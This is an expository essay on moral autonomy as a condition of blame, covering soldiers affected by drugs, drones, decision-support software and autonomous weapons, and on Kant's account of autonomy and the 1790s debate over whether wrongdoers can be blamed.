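# Moral autonomy as a precondition for moral responsibility, and military technologies that erode it

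## What is moral autonomy, and what does it have to do with blame?

Moral autonomy is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, judge by them and act on that judgement. The idea comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that morality rests on a rational being's capacity to govern itself by principles it gives itself. Military ethicists use the idea to assess weapons, drugs and software. They argue that only a person who can make moral choices deserves blame for a bad one. An army that weakens this capacity in its soldiers, or takes the choice away from them, may then cause wrongful deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The military ethicist C. Anthony Pfaff gave the argument its modern form in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020).

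A soldier at a checkpoint signals to a car coming towards him at dusk, but it does not slow down. He fires, and the car turns out to have carried a family. Whether he deserves blame depends on how much he could see, how long he had, and whether he gave the warnings his instructions required. We can now change the case one detail at a time.

Suppose his sergeant shouts at him to shoot. The order may help his defence if refusing would have had serious consequences for him, or if he had good reason to think the sergeant had seen something he had missed. But the philosopher David Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, holds that a superior's order does not excuse manifestly illegal acts, which are plainly wrong, such as deliberately targeting non-combatants or executing prisoners. The order would not excuse the soldier if the family had been standing beside the car with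 their hands up.

Or suppose he has been awake for two days on stimulants his commanders handed out. The Islamic State, for example, gave its fighters Captagon, an amphetamine, to keep them awake, dull their pain and make them euphoric (Pfaff). One member spoke of going into battle "not caring whether you lived or died". Blaming the soldier seems unfair if the drug kept him from seeing the danger to the people in the car as a reason to wait, or if he saw it but couldn't stop himself. It seems less unfair if he took the pills freely, knowing what they would do to him.

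If he were instead in a control room on another continent, watching the car through a drone's camera, nobody would be shooting at him, and he might well have more time than the man at the checkpoint. Distance alone would give him no obvious excuse, but a blurred picture might if it hid the children in the back seat.

Now suppose a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks options for a person to decide on, marks the car as hostile and prompts him to approve a strike. How much he is to blame depends largely on whether he could have checked the recommendation, and looking inside the program may not help him. Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that machine-learning systems are typically opaque even to experts, who cannot tell how a system identified a pattern or even what the pattern is.

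In the last variant, the soldier is asleep when an autonomous weapon system fires on the car. He switched it on some hours earlier, and once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. He never decided to kill these people, so nobody can blame him for deciding to. But he did decide to switch the weapon on, and other people decided to build it, buy it and put it there.

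In all of these cases, we can ask whether the soldier had a fair chance to do the right thing. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, base their theory on the idea that blame presupposes that the wrongdoer had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They reach this idea by studying excuses, which they distinguish from justifications. A soldier who shows that the car carried a bomb offers a justification, since he denies that he did wrong. If he instead shows that the stimulants had wrecked his judgement, he offers an excuse, because he admits the wrong but denies that he was responsible for it. Some excuses, such as insanity, appeal to damaged mental capacities. Others appeal to the situation, as when someone uses threats to coerce a perfectly competent person.

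### Moral autonomy and its namesakes

For Brink and Nelkin, these mental capacities are a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act accordingly. They call the pair normative competence, which is very close to moral autonomy as defined above. Pfaff similarly describes the ability to gather and assess the information relevant to a moral choice and then act on it. Kant's notion of autonomy is more demanding. He holds that the will is autonomous when it is a law to itself. In heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, the will takes its principle from something outside its own reason, such as a desire or a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) follows Kant in defining moral autonomy as the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself.

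Personal autonomy, as distinct from moral autonomy, means running one's life by one's own values and plans, whether or not these are moral. A conscript who wanted to be a baker has lost much of it, since the army decides where he sleeps and what he does all day, but he may still judge as well as anyone whether to fire on the car.

Personal and moral autonomy are easy to confuse in military medicine. The US military once obtained a waiver that let it give soldiers pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to protect them against nerve agent, without their consent. Pfaff treats consent as an expression of moral autonomy. Under the distinction drawn here, however, the waiver reduced the soldiers' personal autonomy, because it took away some of their say over their own bodies. Whether the drug affected their judgement about whom to shoot is a separate question.

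Someone can live by his own values and still lack moral autonomy. The philosopher Susan Wolf invented such a man, JoJo, whose case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*. A sadistic dictator brings JoJo up, and JoJo grows into the same kind of tyrant. He tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is happy to be a man who wants this. Wolf argues that blaming him may still be unfair, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that what he does is wrong. Other philosophers reject this conclusion.

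The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible and independent person, from autonomy as an ideal that few people, if any, ever reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to attribute it to most adults. An argument about soldiers and blame needs only basic autonomy, so it isn't undermined by the fact that soldiers, like everyone else, fall short of perfect self-government.

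Moral autonomy also differs from political autonomy and machine autonomy. A people or state has political autonomy when it makes its own laws, but the soldiers of a sovereign state may still have no idea what they are doing. A machine has autonomy when it can carry out a task without human input. Müller calls this the weaker, technical notion, which is a matter of degree and always relative to human control, and contrasts it with the stronger notion on which philosophers base responsibility and personhood. Anything responsible must be autonomous in the strong sense. A machine can have a great deal of technical autonomy without raising the question of whether it is responsible.

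Calling a weapon autonomous does not imply that it has moral autonomy. Pfaff borrows an illustration from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on the ethics of machines. They place tools on two separate scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to ethical concerns. A hammer has neither. A rifle has no autonomy, but its safety catch reflects a concern about whom it might hurt. An autopilot that limits how steeply the aircraft banks, for the passengers' comfort, has some of both. The concern built into the rifle and the autopilot belongs to their designers.

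### Responsibility, accountability and the two conditions

To be morally responsible for an act is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. "Responsibility" has other meanings that cause confusion in military settings. An officer can "have responsibility" for a village, meaning a duty to protect it, but that duty alone does not make her blameworthy when somebody burns it down. Causing a harm is also different from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for it.

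Accountability is being answerable to others, who may demand reasons or impose sanctions. Pfaff illustrates military accountability with two cases from Afghanistan. In the first, an American air strike killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital. Nobody involved had meant to hit a hospital. The strike resulted from bad instructions, poor procedures, faulty communication and targeting equipment, and possibly some recklessness, but the military still held people accountable. In the second, a court found Staff Sergeant Robert Bales guilty of murdering 16 Afghan civilians, and nobody above him in the chain of command was held accountable. One reason is that command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for their troops' crimes, requires some wrongful act or negligence by the commander.

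Philosophers often use "accountability" more narrowly. Gary Watson, whose usage Brink and Nelkin adopt, distinguishes it from attributability. An act is attributable to someone when it reflects the quality of that person's will. Suppose a man with a severe mental illness attacks a comrade out of real malice. The attack is attributable to him, but if the illness left him no opportunity to do otherwise, he is not accountable for it and resentment towards him is inappropriate. Most arguments about soldiers, weapons and blame concern accountability in this sense.

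According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Responsibility* traces both to Aristotle, who required that a blameworthy act originate in the agent and that the agent know what he is doing.

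The control condition requires that the agent control the act. A gunner does not meet it if an explosion throws him against his weapon and the weapon fires and kills a bystander, because he did not control the movement that fired it.

The knowledge condition says that the agent knew, or should have known, what the act involved. Take an artillery officer who shells a building that her map marks as an ammunition store. It is now a clinic. She has full control of the guns, and her trouble is what she does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things that a blameworthy agent seems to need some awareness of, and they fit her case well:

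- what she is doing (shelling a clinic, not just "shelling grid square 14")
- its moral significance
- its likely consequences
- the alternatives open to her, such as waiting for a fresh photograph

Philosophers dispute each item. On moral significance, some require that the agent believe the act is wrong, while others require only that she know the facts that make it wrong, in this case, that there are patients inside.

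Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. If a corrected map lay on the officer's desk and she did not bother to open it, most philosophers would still blame her for the shelling, because she is to blame for leaving the map unread. Some hold that she is to blame only if she was consciously aware, when she left it unread, that doing so was wrong. Others reply that a person could then escape blame by never thinking about what she does.

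Blame requires moral autonomy. A person who cannot recognise moral reasons cannot grasp the moral significance of an act, even with an accurate map. A person who recognises them but cannot act on them lacks the control that makes blame fair. But moral autonomy is not enough for blame, since the officer with the outdated map and the gunner may both have excellent moral judgement and still not be blameworthy.

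### What a technology can do to a person who chooses

Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having the capacity to recognise and follow moral reasons. People who lack this capacity have an excuse, but people who have it and fail to use it properly do not. If that failure were an excuse, no wrongdoer would ever be responsible, since every culpable wrong involves some such failure.

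John Doris and Dominic Murphy have argued for a very broad excuse for wartime atrocities that covers even the guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They draw on psychological experiments in which small changes of circumstance lead ordinary people to behave badly. Brink answers that such findings show how people behave under pressure but do not by themselves show that they were unable to behave otherwise. Evidence has to show that inability to support an excuse. Likewise, a finding that soldiers kill more readily with some new piece of equipment would support an excuse only if it showed that they were unable to refrain.

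A technology can interfere with moral choice in four ways.

A military technology can damage a soldier's capacity for moral autonomy, as a drug would if it stopped the soldier from registering that other people are in danger or from checking an impulse. The damage can be temporary or limited to some choices. Brink and Nelkin note that impairments range from a lifelong phobia that affects a narrow range of choices to a short spell of dementia, brought on by dehydration, that affects nearly all of them.

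A military technology can leave a soldier's moral judgement intact but stop him from using it on a particular occasion, as when a system gives him only three seconds to approve a strike. This is not always clearly distinct from damaging the capacity itself. Brink allows that noise, exhaustion and split-second decisions in the heat of battle can impair the ability to tell right from wrong, so a bad enough situation can temporarily damage the capacity.

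A military technology can corrupt the information this capacity works with. The operator with the blurred picture reasons well, but from false or incomplete information. If he has an excuse, it falls under the knowledge condition, and it is weaker if he ignored a reason to distrust the picture.

Technology can also remove the opportunity to choose, as the autonomous weapon does for the sleeping soldier. His capacities are intact and nobody has misled him, but he made no decision about this car. Any blame must therefore be for an earlier decision, whether his or somebody else's.

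One device may do several of these things at once. Targeting software, for example, can give an operator a mistaken identification and too little time to question it.

### The argument

With these terms in place, Pfaff's argument comes down to four steps:

1. Moral autonomy is the basis of morality, because without the ability to make moral choices there would be no morality at all.
2. Moral responsibility requires moral autonomy. If factors independent of a person's will determine her choices, she cannot be fully responsible for them.
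3. Whatever undermines moral autonomy therefore calls either for a prohibition or for a justification of why people should permit it.
4. Certain military technologies undermine moral autonomy.

It follows that states must either prohibit those technologies or justify having them. The first three steps are philosophical. The fourth depends on facts about drugs, machines and the people who use them, and "undermine" there can refer to any of the four kinds of interference. Pfaff's examples involve different kinds. Enhancements that suppress fear or heighten aggression affect the capacity, while artificial intelligence can replace the human decision altogether. He does not use the argument to demand a ban. In his view, a state also fails its citizens morally if it leaves them exposed to less scrupulous enemies, so it may sometimes have to develop such technologies.

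## Why did Kant make autonomy the basis of morality?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that moral requirements get their authority from the rational will. This is a stronger claim than Pfaff's first step, which is only that morality needs people who can make moral choices. Kant says earlier philosophers saw that duty subjects people to laws, but it never occurred to them that people give themselves these laws (4:432). Numbers like this one give the volume and page in the Prussian Academy's edition of his works, and most translations print them in the margin.

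### From duty to autonomy

Suppose a lieutenant has to write the report on a checkpoint shooting, and the truth will embarrass her platoon. Most people would say that she ought not to lie, whatever she wants. Kant thinks all moral requirements are like this, and he calls them categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative, by contrast, tells a person what to do given an end she has chosen. "Hand the report in on time if you want to be promoted" is hypothetical, because it no longer applies to the lieutenant if she gives up on promotion.

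Kant looks for the source of such a requirement by elimination. Suppose a moral principle came from something outside the will's own reason, such as a desire, a custom or a command. It could direct the lieutenant only if she had some interest in that thing, or if somebody coerced her (4:433). Her principle would then be that she ought to do one thing because she wills something else (4:441). This is a hypothetical imperative, and it would not bind anyone who did not care about that other thing. Kant calls all such principles heteronomous.

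Kant then considers the sources of morality that other philosophers had proposed (4:441–443). Some had based morality on happiness. Kant replies that good conduct does not always make people happy, and that a man who behaves well for the sake of his own happiness has only learned to calculate better. The Scottish-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson had based it on moral feeling, a special sense by which we approve of virtue. Kant finds this less objectionable, but objects that feelings differ in strength from person to person, so they provide no common standard, and nobody can judge for others by his own feelings. Others had based morality on the ideal of perfection. Kant considers this too vague to guide anyone, and says that philosophers who try to make it precise tend to assume the morality they wanted to explain.

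Kant argued that morality cannot be based on God's will. If we follow God's commands because God is good, we must already have a concept of goodness to recognise this, so the explanation is circular. If we leave out God's goodness, only power and vengeance remain, and a system built on those would be the opposite of morality (4:443). In a later list of foundations he rejected, Kant added education and the civil constitution, which cover custom and law. A man who keeps his word only because his people brought him up to has no reason to keep it once he stops caring about his upbringing.

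This elimination leaves out one rival. Schaab, in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, points out that the British philosopher W. D. Ross agreed with Kant that duties bind us whatever we want, but denied that the will is a law to itself. Ross thought some acts are right or wrong because of the fundamental nature of the universe. To exclude this view, Kant needs a further claim about motives, which Schaab finds in the discussion of the good will at the start of the *Groundwork*. A man who helps others because their suffering pains him does what duty requires, but only as long as his sympathy lasts. Another man, who feels no sympathy, may help from duty. Both aim to relieve suffering, so the greater moral worth of the second man's action cannot lie in its purpose (4:397–400). Kant adds that an object outside the will can move a person only through an inclination.

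If that is true, Ross's duties could move only people who happened to want to do their duty. But Ross can deny it and say that seeing that an act is wrong can be enough to make a person refrain. Kant's case for autonomy is weakest here, since it depends on a theory of motivation that his opponents need not accept. Pfaff's first step is easier to defend, because Ross could agree that a duty nobody could recognise or act on would make little sense.

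Once Kant sets aside every object the will might pursue, only the form of a law is left, which is the idea of a principle that holds for every rational being. The will can test its own policies, or maxims, by asking whether it could will them as universal laws (4:402, 4:421). Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing (4:422). The lieutenant's lie fails the test for the same reason. If officers lied whenever the truth was embarrassing, nobody would believe their reports. A will that governs itself by this test needs no law from anywhere else, and in this sense an autonomous will is a law to itself (4:440).

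The same truthful report can rest on either kind of principle. If the lieutenant tells the truth to protect her good name, which is close to Kant's own example (4:441), or because she fears a court martial, her principle is heteronomous. It gives her no reason to be honest once she is sure that nobody will find out. If she tells the truth because she could not will that everyone lie in her position, her principle is autonomous, and it applies even when a lie would do her no harm. Strictly speaking, we should not call the report itself autonomous or heteronomous because, as *About the Groundwork* notes, Kant used these words for wills and principles and never for actions.

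### Lawmakers and their dignity

Kant states the categorical imperative in several versions, which he regards as formulas of a single law. In the Autonomy Formula, he describes the will of every rational being as one that makes universal law (4:431–432). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* restates this as an instruction to act so that you could be making universal laws through your maxims. This puts the agent in the position of a lawmaker, which the otherwise similar test of universal law does not. People often follow laws out of self-interest, as many taxpayers do. Kant argues that a supreme lawmaker could not act on self-interest, because the lawmaker would then need another law to determine when that interest was acceptable (4:432).

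The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares autonomy with political freedom. The citizens of a free state live under laws that are in some sense their own, because they voted for them or elected the people who did. If an occupying power imposed the same laws on another country, those laws would have no legitimate authority there. In the same way, the moral law has authority over a person because it comes from her own reason.

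Kant owed part of this idea to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote that only moral liberty makes people masters of themselves, since following appetite alone is slavery and obeying a law one prescribes to oneself is freedom. Rousseau thought people gain this liberty when they leave the state of nature and form a political community, whereas Kant attributes autonomy to every rational being, whether or not it belongs to a state. Two free countries can pass different tax laws, but in Kant's view all rational beings arrive at the same moral law because they all have the same reason.

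Kant pictures rational beings as fellow lawmakers in a "realm of ends" (4:433), in which everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something else can take its place. Skill and hard work have a market price, so we can replace one good carpenter with another. Keeping promises on principle has a dignity, because nothing could make up for its absence (4:434–435). Kant traces this dignity to the share morality gives a rational being in making universal law, and concludes that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of human beings and of every rational nature (4:436).

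### Freedom and the fact of reason

Up to this point, Kant has argued only that morality, if it is real, requires autonomy. He acknowledges that he has yet to show that morality is "no figment of the mind" (4:445). In the last part of the *Groundwork* he tries to show this by arguing from freedom.

A will is free in the negative sense if it can act without alien causes determining it (4:446). Schaab explains that these causes include a person's own desires and character as well as threats and manipulation. Positive freedom is autonomy, which Kant derives from negative freedom. He argues that the will is a kind of cause and that every cause works according to some law. A free will cannot work according to the laws of nature, since something else would then determine it, so it must follow a law of its own (4:446–447). He concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing,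 which makes it hard to see how anyone could freely do wrong.

This step is too quick, because a negatively free will might follow some non-moral principle of its own, such as always taking the best means to its ends (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Even if it must follow a law that holds for all rational beings, Kant has not shown that this law would require people to test their maxims in the way he describes.

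Kant also has to show that people are free. He does not claim to prove this, but argues that a rational being cannot act except "under the idea of freedom", and that this makes it free for practical purposes (4:448). When the lieutenant decides what to write, she has to treat the decision as hers to make. If she thought an impulse was steering her judgement, she could no longer regard it as the judgement of her own reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acting under the idea of freedom from believing that one is free or feeling free. A determinist, who believes that earlier causes settle everything he does, still has to decide what to have for lunch. In the same way, biologists ask what an organ is for without believing that anyone designed it.

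Kant then noticed what looked like a circle in his reasoning (4:450). We assume we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, then say we are under moral laws because we are free. He responded by distinguishing two standpoints. As parts of the world we perceive, we act on desires according to natural laws. As reasoning beings, we count ourselves as members of an "intelligible world", where those laws do not apply (4:452–453). Commentators still disagree about whether he meant two worlds or two ways of looking at one.

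Kant reverses the argument in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which we cannot derive from anything more basic, and infers our freedom from it. He asks us to imagine a man who says that he can't resist his lust when the opportunity arises. If the man were to be hanged on a gallows outside the house immediately after satisfying his lust, he would surely find that he could resist. Kant then supposes that the man's prince threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he knows that he ought to.

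This describes well how people think when they face a moral demand. It does not refute determinism, because a determinist can say that the man is wrong about what he could do. A sceptic about morality will reject the starting point.

### Three readings of autonomy

According to Schaab, Kant's idea of autonomy has three parts. The first is a metaphysical property, the will's independence from all empirical causes. The second is a normative principle, to act only on maxims that we could will as universal laws. The third is a psychological capacity to recognise the moral law and be moved by it, as the Kant scholar Andrews Reath has also argued.

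These differences matter for any claim that a technology undermines autonomy. An amphetamine can affect only the psychological capacity, or a person's use of it. It cannot alter a principle, and because it is an empirical cause, it cannot remove a freedom that Kant places beyond the reach of such causes. A military ethicist who says that drugs reduce autonomy must therefore mean the capacity, and needs psychological evidence to support the claim.

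Scholars also disagree about whether people literally make the moral law. Reath takes the idea of legislation seriously. As Schaab reports his view, autonomy gives the rational will a kind of sovereignty, so that it answers only to itself. Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek deny that Kant thought anyone legislates the categorical imperative. On their reading, we give ourselves only the particular moral laws that follow from it, such as a law against false promises. They take the categorical imperative itself to be a basic principle of reason, which Kant calls the principle of autonomy because it tells us to choose maxims as if we were making laws for everyone. Schaab regards the dispute as open, but thinks that on any plausible reading the will finds the moral law within itself, not outside.

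In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (2004), Paul Guyer argues that free choice is Kant's basic value and that Kant values reason as the means to it. On this reading, we should follow universal laws because doing so preserves everyone's freedom to choose and pursue their own ends. Guyer relies partly on lectures Kant gave in the autumn of 1784, while he was writing the *Groundwork*. Kant told his students that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, and that "Reason is merely a means" (27:1321).

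Schaab thinks that Guyer and some other scholars reverse Kant's view when they come close to treating autonomy as important independently of the moral law. If people acted morally in order to protect autonomy as something valuable, they would be acting for the sake of an object, and Kant holds that anyone who does so acts from inclination. Their principle would be heteronomous, even though the object was autonomy itself.

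Schaab therefore explains dignity through the moral law, which tells us to act only on maxims that every rational being could will. Autonomy makes a person one of those beings, and her dignity consists in being one of them. Suppose the lieutenant is considering deceiving the villagers near her checkpoint. On Guyer's reading, she should ask what the deception would do to their freedom, because that freedom is the most valuable thing there is. On Schaab's, she should ask whether the villagers could rationally will her maxim too. The two readings will usually lead her to the same answer, but for different reasons.

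Kant says in the *Groundwork* that a categorical imperative would need something of absolute worth as its ground (4:428), which favours Guyer, but he also says that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it (4:436), which favours Schaab. The second remark fits better with the rest of the argument, since Kant has just rejected every theory that starts from a valuable object. Guyer's most explicit evidence comes from Kant's lectures, which survive only in students' notes.

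If Schaab is right, we cannot conclude that a technology is wrong just because autonomy is precious and the technology reduces it. We would have to show that the people affected could not rationally will such treatment, which brings in the Humanity Formula, Kant's ban on using people merely as means.

### Could we repeal a law that we made?

A club that bans smoking can lift the ban next week. Similarly, if the lieutenant's own will made the law against lying, it seems that she could suspend it until she has handed in her report. But then the law would not bind her unconditionally, and Kant would have failed to explain how moral laws can.

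Kantians begin their reply by distinguishing the author of a law, who determines its content, from the lawgiver, who makes it binding. According to Schaab, Kant seems to think that the moral law has no author. Reason alone determines its content, so the lieutenant cannot change it. This is only a partial answer, since she might still be able to release herself from the law.

Some interpreters add that the lawgiver is the unchanging pure practical reason that the lieutenant shares with all other rational beings, not the lieutenant with her fears and ambitions. *About the Groundwork* argues more boldly that if we exist outside time as lawmakers, we cannot later repeal the law, because there is no before and after. This answers the objection only for readers who are willing to believe that part of them exists outside time.

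Christine Korsgaard's reply requires less metaphysics. She holds that the moral law is a constitutive principle of action, so nobody can act without being guided by it. Schaab repeats her example of building a house. Someone who is not trying to put up a shelter from the weather is not building a house, and someone who tries but leaves holes in the roof is building one badly. The standard comes from the activity itself. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that we make ourselves unified agents, rather than collections of impulses, by governing ourselves according to the categorical imperative. The lieutenant can therefore break this law, but she cannot repeal it and still be an agent.

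The philosopher David Enoch has objected that a person might not care whether they count as an agent in Korsgaard's sense. Kantians answer that people have no choice, because everyone alive has to do something, and even doing nothing would be a decision. This reply seems to show that people must act, and perhaps that they must take the means to their ends. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chasm between that and the conclusion that every rational agent must obey the categorical imperative, and Korsgaard's critics doubt that she has crossed it.

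John Rawls and Stephen Darwall both treat self-legislation as something people do in relation to one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls says that people act autonomously when they act on principles they would choose as free and equal rational beings. To work out what these are, he imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in society. A rich man cannot demand low taxes on the rich if he doesn't know that he is rich. He also cannot repeal the principles when he finds out, because he would have chosen them without that knowledge.

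Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), starts with the demands that people make on each other. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that you are in pain and hope that he wants to stop it. Or you could demand that he move, which assumes that you have the authority to demand it and that he can recognise this authority and act on it. Darwall thinks moral obligations are demands of this second kind, which people make on one another, and on themselves, as equal members of a moral community. A person cannot cancel such an obligation alone, because the other members have the authority to hold her to it. They can fairly do so only if she can accept the demand and act on it, which is why Darwall thinks accountability presupposes autonomy.

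## If autonomy means following the moral law, can wrongdoers be blamed?

Suppose the lieutenant gives in and writes a false report. Kant says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same (4:446–447), and she has broken a moral law. It seems to follow that her will was not free. If blame requires freedom, nobody can blame her or any other wrongdoer. This would also undermine Pfaff's argument, since a drug cannot take away a responsibility that wrongdoers never had.

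Kant concluded that a free will is under the moral law by treating the will as a kind of cause and the moral law as the law by which this cause works. If the moral law governs a free will as gravity governs a falling stone, a free will cannot disobey it, and some of Kant's first readers took him to mean this. A will could be under the moral law without obeying it if that law were instead like a speed limit, which still applies to drivers who break it.

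### Schmid's obstacles and Reinhold's choice

In 1788 J. A. H. Ulrich, a critic of Kant, argued that whatever happens is either necessary or a matter of chance. He also asked why people ever act badly if their true self is purely rational and its causality follows the moral law. *C.C.E. Schmid and the Doctrine of Intelligible Fatalism* (Walsh, 2023) reconstructs the answer Schmid gave in 1790 in Kant's defence. Schmid rejected chance as irrational, so he concluded that when reason fails to make someone act well, something must have stopped it. He argued that a desire could not have done so, because desires belong to the world of appearances, and appearances cannot affect what underlies them. He therefore placed the obstacle outside experience, where we can know nothing more about it. Schmid called his doctrine "intelligible fatalism", using Kant's word for what we can think but never perceive.

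On this view, only moral actions are free. When the lieutenant lied, an unknown obstacle blocked her reason, which could not have overcome it. Karl Heinrich Heydenreich objected in an anonymous review that the view left no room for a genuine theory of duty. The philosopher J. G. Fichte wrote that it put an end to blame and merit.

Schmid thought that people could go on blaming each other as before, because nobody can tell when such an obstacle is at work, so they can't take it into account when deciding what to do. Walsh defends him on this point, arguing that Schmid's theory of agency covers only reasons that a person can consciously consider. Seiriol Morgan replies in *The Problem of Imputability in the Kantian Aftermath* (2026) that a wrongdoer doesn't need to know what the obstacle was. The lieutenant knows that she lied and, if Schmid is right, that her reason could not have prevented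 it, which is enough to excuse her.

Morgan has the stronger argument on Kant's own terms. Walsh sees Schmid as a forerunner of modern compatibilism, which holds that people can be free and responsible even if causes determine everything they do. But Kant dismissed the compatibilism of his own day as a "wretched subterfuge" (5:96).

Karl Leonhard Reinhold, then the best-known populariser of Kant's philosophy, tried in 1792 to show that wrongdoers can be blamed. He defined free will as a person's capacity to determine herself for or against the moral law. Obeying the law and breaking it are then two uses of one capacity, as Walsh (2023) explains in *K.L. Reinhold's Account of Free Will in Relation to Kant's Religion*. On this view, the lieutenant would have been free whichever report she wrote, so she is to blame for the false one.

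In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant refused to define freedom as the power to choose for or against the moral law, though he admitted that experience often shows people choosing against it (6:226). He described the possibility of departing from the law as an inability (6:227). Similarly, people who can do arithmetic sometimes get sums wrong, but we would not define skill at arithmetic as the power to get them right or wrong. Reinhold protested that he could make sense of Kant's remarks only as intelligible fatalism, and Kant never replied.

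### The will that makes laws and the will that chooses

The usual solution relies on a distinction that Kant drew in the same passage. *Wille*, which Kant identifies with practical reason, is the source of laws, and *Willkür*, the power of choice, is the source of maxims. Kant says that *Wille* is neither free nor unfree because it does not choose actions, so only *Willkür* can be free. The Kant scholar Henry Allison, whom Geiger (2022) discusses in *Kant's Reciprocity Thesis as a Response to Schelling's Critique*, compares the two to the legislative and executive functions of a government. The lieutenant's *Wille* forbids the lie, but through her *Willkür* she adopts a policy of lying when the truth is embarrassing. Because she chose that policy, the lie can be imputed to her, which in Kant's terms means that she can be judged its author.

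This works only if the lieutenant's fear of embarrassment did not simply cause her lie. Kant holds that impulses determine an animal's choices but can only affect a human's (6:213). He adds in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that an incentive can move a person to act only if she has incorporated it into her maxim (6:24). On this account, the lieutenant made it her rule to let embarrassment count for more than honesty. *Kant's Empowering Conception of Humanity* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, contrasts this with a "combat model", in which people do evil because their inclinations overpower them.

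To explain how someone could freely choose what her own reason forbids, Timmons, in *Evil and Imputation in Kant's Ethics*, distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain why a person acted, from justifying reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. The lieutenant's motivating reason was to spare her platoon embarrassment. That reason lets us understand the lie as something she did, rather than something that happened to her, but it does not justify the lie, which can therefore be both irrational and imputable to her.

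Timmons also mentions a smoker who desperately wants to quit and does not see her craving as a reason to smoke. If Kant is right, the craving moves her only because she has chosen to let it. This is much harder to believe about a craving than about embarrassment, and the difference matters for drugs.

In the *Religion*, Kant traces particular bad maxims to a supreme maxim that puts self-love before morality. He calls this radical evil and says it affects all human beings, yet he insists that each person freely adopts it, because otherwise it could not be imputed to them (6:25). No deeper maxim could explain why a person adopts it, and Kant accepts that the reason must remain inscrutable. His case for its universality is weak because, as Timmons points out, he relies on experience to support a supposedly necessary truth. But we can blame the lieutenant without settling these problems, provided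 she freely chose to lie.

In the late nineteenth century, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick criticized Kant for using "freedom" in two senses. Sidgwick called the first good or rational freedom, which people have to the extent that they act rationally. He called the second neutral or moral freedom, which people have because they can choose between good and evil. The lieutenant was free only in the neutral sense when she lied, and that freedom is what makes her blameworthy.

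According to Geiger, Allison replies that Kant dealt with this distinction in the *Religion* and *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Sidgwick's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the *Groundwork*, where Kant describes a free will as a cause that works according to immutable laws (4:446). Given the later distinction, responsibility requires the capacity for autonomy but not its exercise. The lieutenant deserves blame because she acted on a heteronomous principle when she could have acted on an autonomous one.

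### Does the solution cost the moral law its authority?

Paul Guyer, in *Kant's Impact on Moral Philosophy* (2024), treats the quarrel of the 1790s as mostly a series of misunderstandings. On his account, Schmid was only describing Ulrich's position, Reinhold mistook Schmid for a fatalist, and Kant objected only to what Reinhold had put into a definition. Guyer holds that all three agreed that people freely choose whether to follow the law. Morgan replies to Guyer in a paper that the *Kantian Review* accepted in February 2026. Morgan and Walsh both think Schmid did hold the doctrine, and Walsh finds it in every edition of Schmid's book.

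Morgan also argues that the quarrel exposed a real dilemma. For Kant, the moral law binds the will because it is the will's own law. If the will by its nature tends only towards this law, then something outside it must explain why people do wrong, and Schmid's obstacles return. If instead the will tends towards neither good nor evil, as Reinhold's definition suggests, then the law must come to it from outside, and we can ask why the will should obey. Kant had raised this objection against basing morality on God's commands, and F. W. J. Schelling raised it against Reinhold in 1797.

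If Kant said that the will tends towards both good and evil, he could easily explain why people do wrong. But the tendency to evil would then belong to the will as much as the moral law does, and following the law would look optional.

Morgan argues that wrongdoing can tempt a free will only by offering it some kind of freedom. He suggests that this is licence, the freedom to indulge any whim regardless of other people. But licence defeats itself, because someone who resolves to follow her whims has to get them from her inclinations, so she ends up in heteronomy, and she can never satisfy them all. The will can therefore choose evil while still having better reason to choose good. Morgan thinks Kant had something like this in mind when he described choosing against the law as an inability.

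Morgan offers this as a rough argument. The lieutenant could say that she never wanted unlimited freedom and lied only to protect her platoon, so Morgan would need to show that even an act like hers is a bid for licence. He would also need to show that a self-defeating aim is morally forbidden, and not just unwise. A remark that baffled Reinhold does little to settle what Kant thought. Still, the dilemma does limited harm to the argument about soldiers. It threatens Kant's explanation of why the moral law binds us, but people can reject that explanation and still believe that a wrongdoer could have acted well.

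### Can a drug reach a capacity outside nature?

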